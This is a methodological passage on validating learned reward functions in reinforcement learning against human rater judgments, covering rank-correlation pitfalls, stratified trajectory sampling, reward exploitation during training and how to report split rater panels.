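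On the humanoid tasks, the raters gave much lower scores than the benchmark did, and they were probably right. The benchmark rewards an upright posture and forward speed when walking, and agents got this reward by flailing. Nine of the 67 agents got more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also scripted two robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these received comparable rewards. Of the 73 naturalness ratings in this domain, 70 were the lowest possible. A rank correlation is useless for such ratings because they barely vary, even though the raters' judgment is clear.

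A researcher can't tell from a low correlation alone whether to fix the metric or give the raters better information. To find out, the researcher can watch the clips on which the metric and the raters differ most and check what the raters could see. Both raters were authors and knew the purpose of the study, so outside experts might judge differently, although they would presumably also fail a robot that hops backwards.

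The researchers also compared the raters with an AI judge, the vision-language model Claude Opus 5. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.23 on average, whether the agents were weak, middling or good. The judge was about as accurate as the raters on weak agents and slightly more accurate on middling ones, but on good agents its average difference from the benchmark rose to about 0.42. The researchers conclude that the judge's ranking signal weakens as agents improve.

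That conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from the differences alone. A judge that scored every good agent 0.4 too low would still rank them perfectly. The researchers would need the rank correlation among the good agents to settle the question. In any case, an overall correlation may come mostly from telling bad agents from good ones, which is little use to a researcher choosing between two good ones.

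### Trajectories that are easy to tell apart

The researchers chose the clips to cover a range of benchmark scores. The 2025 TAC study similarly took four of its 12 runs from each of three levels of performance. Muslimani and colleagues sensibly recommend varied runs, since similar runs may not reveal mistakes in how the reward function treats other situations, but variety also makes a high score easier to get.

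Twelve runs make 66 pairs. If they come from three levels with four runs each, 48 of the pairs compare runs from different levels. A metric that orders the three levels correctly but orders the runs within each at random has an expected tau of 48/66, or 0.73. A metric that orders the levels correctly and gives all the runs in a level the same score has a tau-b of 0.85. Neither metric shows which of two good runs is better. Wide gaps between levels also raise the agreement between raters, so comparing the metric's agreement with the raters' doesn't remove the problem.

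Muslimani and colleagues tested whether 12 runs were enough by scoring 54 reward functions on small samples and on 1,200 runs. The scores from 12 runs had an average Kendall's tau of 0.83 with those from 1,200; with 25 runs, it was 0.93. A tau of 0.83 means that about 9% of pairs of reward functions change order, which is acceptable for a first screening. But the test used the task's own score instead of human rankings. The small samples and the larger set both covered all three levels, so the test can't show how much the levels raise the score.

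A simple remedy is to report agreement separately for pairs from different levels and pairs within a level. The metric that orders runs at random within levels would score 1 on the first and about 0 on the second. For an agent that is already good, only comparisons among good runs are relevant. Those comparisons are also the noisiest, so they need more raters.

### Good rankings and poor training

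A reward function can rank recordings well and still train a bad agent. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) describes an experiment in which a simulated agent had to push blocks into a goal area. The researchers compared several learned reward functions with the true reward on 400 recordings held back from training. One had a tau of 0.61 and another had 0.52. Agents trained on the first got no blocks close to the goal, while agents trained on the second did much better.

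The reward function with the higher tau gave a high reward at the end of failed runs too. Mattson and colleagues suggest that the method behind it had learned to treat the last frames of every recording as a success. More generally, they note that the correlation can be high even when the reward function is wrong about a small but critical set of situations.

Training makes such mistakes worse because it favours behaviour that exploits them. Suppose a reward function adds a point for every metre the delivery robot moves towards the door and deducts nothing for moving away. If every recorded robot headed almost straight for the door, the reward function may rank the recordings perfectly. But a robot trained on it can score higher by shuttling back and forth, a behaviour the experts never saw.

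The Lunar Lander results show the same problem on a smaller scale. Agents trained with one participant's weights, which had a TAC of 0.68, never reached the pad, while agents trained with another's, which had a TAC of 0.62, landed successfully every time. Across all 11 participants, the rank correlation between TAC and success was about 0.65, so TAC was informative but couldn't replace training an agent.

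Wang and colleagues point out that testing a reward function by training agents on it mixes the quality of the function with the success of the training, so a good reward function can look bad because the learning algorithm was unstable or had poor settings. Using several algorithms and starting points reduces this risk. The experts should then rank recordings of the newly trained agents, and the researcher should recompute the agreement on these recordings. If the reward function agreed with the experts on the old recordings but not on the new ones, the agent has probably learned to exploit an error in it.

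### What to report when raters split

Averaging tau over all the raters hides which raters' rankings the metric matches. In the panel with four raters who care about speed and two who care about distance, the two groups rank the runs in opposite orders. A metric that reproduces the speed group's order has a tau of 1 with each of those four raters and −1 with each of the other two, which averages 0.33. In a panel without this split, a metric that matches every rater's ranking weakly could have the same average, but robots trained on the two metrics would behave very differently.

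One solution is to report a score for each group. For the four-rater robot panel, the metric that ranked the runs A, B, D, C, E has a mean rho of 0.85 with raters 1 and 2 and 0.40 with raters 3 and 4. Readers can then decide whether the difference matters for their purpose. The researcher must form the groups without using the metric, for example from the raters' earlier rankings or their stated reasons. If the researcher instead separates the raters who agree with the metric from those who don't, the first group will have a high score because of how it was chosen.

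The other solution is to score the metric only on pairs the raters agree on. The four robot raters are unanimous on five of the ten pairs, and the metric gets four of those right, for a tau of 0.6. Its one mistake is placing D above C. This is stronger evidence against the metric than its low agreement with raters 3 and 4, because all four raters prefer C.

Scores on unanimous pairs will usually be higher than scores on a full set, because unanimous pairs tend to be easier. Some of the agreement may also be luck, since four raters who chose at random would be unanimous on one pair in eight. Most importantly, these scores leave out the trade-offs that divide the panel. A metric could get every unanimous pair right and still rank the faster trajectory higher every time speed conflicts with distance. The researcher should therefore report how many pairs were left and give the scores for each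 group alongside the score on unanimous pairs.
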